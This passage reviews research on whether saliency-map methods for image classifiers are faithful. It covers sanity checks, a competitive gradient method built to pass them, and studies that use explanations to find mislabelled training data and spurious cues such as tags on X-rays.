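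Passing the test does not show that a saliency method is faithful. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the checks can identify only bad explanations, not good ones. Passing is necessary for faithfulness only where the models trained on true and permuted labels use different evidence and a map can show the difference, although people often call it necessary without this qualification. A faithful method might fail on a task like MNIST, where these conditions may not hold.

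A pass should raise confidence in a method only to the extent that faithful methods pass more often than unfaithful ones. Yona and Greenfeld doubt that the weight test can tell good methods apart. On their tasks, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### A method designed to pass

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora modify existing methods so that they pass. They start from gradient times input and compute a map for every class. Let $s_i^c = x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ for class $c$. Their method, Competitive Gradient times Input, keeps the score only if class $c$ wins the pixel:

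$$E_{\text{CGI}}(x)_i = \begin{cases} s_i^c & \text{if } s_i^c > 0 \text{ and } s_i^c \geq s_i^m \text{ for every class } m \\ s_i^c & \text{if } s_i^c < 0 \text{ and } s_i^c \leq s_i^m \text{ for every class } m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Comparing scores across classes makes sense because of completeness, which means that the scores for a class add up to its logit. Each score is then a pixel's contribution to that class. Completeness holds in a ReLU network without bias terms because multiplying the input by $\lambda$ multiplies every logit by $\lambda$. With bias terms it holds only roughly, but in a VGG-19 network the sum of the scores still rose almost linearly with the logit.

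According to Gupta and Arora, the competition should help with randomized networks because, if the gradients are random, each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score. The competition then removes the pixel from the chosen class's map with probability $1 - 1/k$. With ten classes, that would blank 90 per cent of the map.

The figure is slightly too high for their own rule, because a class can also win a pixel with the lowest negative score. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of keeping a pixel is

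$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)$$

About 80 per cent of the map goes blank with ten classes, and about 99.8 per cent with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The argument still holds even with ten classes, because an outline is hard to recognise when four fifths of its pixels are missing.

In a properly trained network, the chosen class usually has a much higher logit than the others, perhaps two or four times as high. Its pixel scores add up to that logit, so it tends to prevail over the other classes at more pixels, and more of its map is kept.

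For the label test, Gupta and Arora trained an AlexNet on MNIST with permuted labels to more than 98 per cent accuracy. In the example they show, the gradient times input map still showed a recognisable 3, but the map from the competitive version did not. They report no similarity scores or seed baseline for this test.

The result shows that the competition removes the outline that the input multiplier puts into the map, but not that the network used the surviving pixels. The blanking argument requires only that the class scores be unrelated, so it would apply equally to random numbers multiplied by the image. A nearly blank map can also be wrong, because the permuted-label model responds to something when it reproduces the label of a training image, and a faithful method should show what that is.

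The competition also changes what the map shows. If a pixel adds 3.0 to the logit for "3" and 3.1 to the logit for "8", the rule deletes it from the map for "3", even though the logit for "3" would fall without it. This is reasonable if the user wants to know why the network chose "3" rather than "8", but misleading if the user wants to know what the logit for "3" depends on. One of the 2018 reviewers predicted that optimizing methods for these checks would probably help, but not advance the field much.

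### Finding wrong training labels

If saliency maps depend on labels, they might help developers find labelling errors. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a test of this with a convolutional network that distinguished birds from dogs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. For a mislabelled image, they then compared the map from this network with the map from a network trained on the image with its correct label.

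The maps hardly changed, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested. The researchers concluded that the methods might be ineffective for finding wrong labels.

However, the network may not have learned many of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2 per cent. If that was measured against the labels as flipped, a network that got every intact label right would have fitted only 32 per cent of the flipped ones. It would still have predicted the true class for the rest, and similar maps would have been accurate. The data randomization test avoids this problem by setting a threshold for training accuracy.

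The two-class task may also hide a change. If the network has a single output, evidence for "bird" is evidence against "dog", so a map of absolute gradients is the same for both answers.

The practical conclusion is probably right anyway, because a developer with a suspect image has only one network and one map, and no second network trained with the correct label for comparison.

The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw images of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For models trained on wrong labels, the median ratings were 1 with the gradient, 2 with SmoothGrad and 1 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Participants rejected the faulty models, but overwhelmingly because of the wrong predictions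 rather than the maps.

Methods that score training examples instead of pixels are better suited to finding mislabelled data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) estimates how much the error on a training example would grow if it were left out of training. A mislabelled example tends to score highly, since little else in the data supports its label. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then simulated a person who checked the highest-scoring emails first. Checking in this order repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss or picking at random.

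In one test in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), influence scores separated flipped from unflipped examples almost perfectly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares definitions of influence by how well they detect wrong labels in CIFAR-10 when 5 to 40 per cent of the labels are corrupted.

### Finding spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Saliency maps are more likely to help detect this kind of cue because it appears at a particular location in the image.

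In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty sky and bamboo scenes with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared the saliency maps with a mask that gave all the importance to the background. When the mask was weighted by the map for the background alone, the SSIM was 0.78 to 0.98. With an unweighted mask, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad scored below 0.1. Users were less certain than these scores suggest. They gave the faulty model median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended it.

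In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users, unlike the researchers in that experiment, do not know what to look for. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they tied one class to a cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as spurious if adding the cue to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them to the tied class, and as normal only if the figure was below 10 per cent for every cue.

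The table gives the SSIM values for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious against normal model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
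| Normal model on tagged images, against a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model did not, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model relies on it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the cue was known.

A user who has never heard of the tag would realistically be looking at untagged images. On these images, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the spurious and normal models, which fits its low sensitivity in the randomization tests. The other three methods gave similarity values below 0.4, which the researchers' rule of thumb would class as weak. Their maps differed between the two models, but perhaps only because the models came from separate training runs, since the comparison has no baseline for models that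 differ only in random seed. A user would also have no way of knowing what the difference meant.

The 2022 study included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants who did not know about the cue gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. The SmoothGrad rating was still 3 among participants who were told about possible cues. Only TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user specifies, lowered the rating to 2, and only among participants who knew about the cues.

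Adebayo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The user should choose images that contain the cue and generate maps for the class it may be tied to. Given the false alarms, it also seems sensible to add the cue to other images and check whether the predictions change.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different starting weights. They trained a classifier to recognise spurious models using maps from 70 of each, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. On simple drawn shapes, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the cue was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise over the whole image, compared with 50 per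 cent for guessing. On images without the cue, it was still right 84 to 90 per cent of the time, provided they came from the class tied to the cue.

They also found a weakness in the SSIM measures. Artificial heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, close to the 1.000 of an ideal heat map, while their own classifier did no better than chance with the noise.

A researcher could apply the same design to the data randomization test by training many models on true labels and many on permuted labels, then testing whether a classifier can tell their maps apart. The experiment would then include variation between training runs, and the classifier's accuracy would be 50 per cent, or chance, on maps that were only noise seeded by the weights. Its accuracy would still be 100 per cent on maps made with the edge-detector trick, so the design measures whether maps carry information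 about the labels, not whether they are faithful.

More recent work is divided. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations follow how prominent a feature is in the image, not how much it reveals about the label. It questions a well-known example in which a saliency map for a classifier of cars and horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was correlated with one class, but a method might have highlighted it even if it had not been. Label permutation could help settle such cases. A watermark shared by many images does little to distinguish them, so if the map still highlights it after permutation, prominence is the likelier explanation.

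*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) is more positive. It adds up saliency scores within meaningful parts of an image, such as objects, and summarises them over many images. This revealed spurious cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* also combines many maps, partly because people cannot see some cues. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray in which a person may see no sign of it.

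Summarizing maps does not help if the cue is missing from the images being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added an artificial patch to training images and applied Grad-CAM to a misclassified test image without the patch. The map could not show the cause of the error, which was visible only in the training data.
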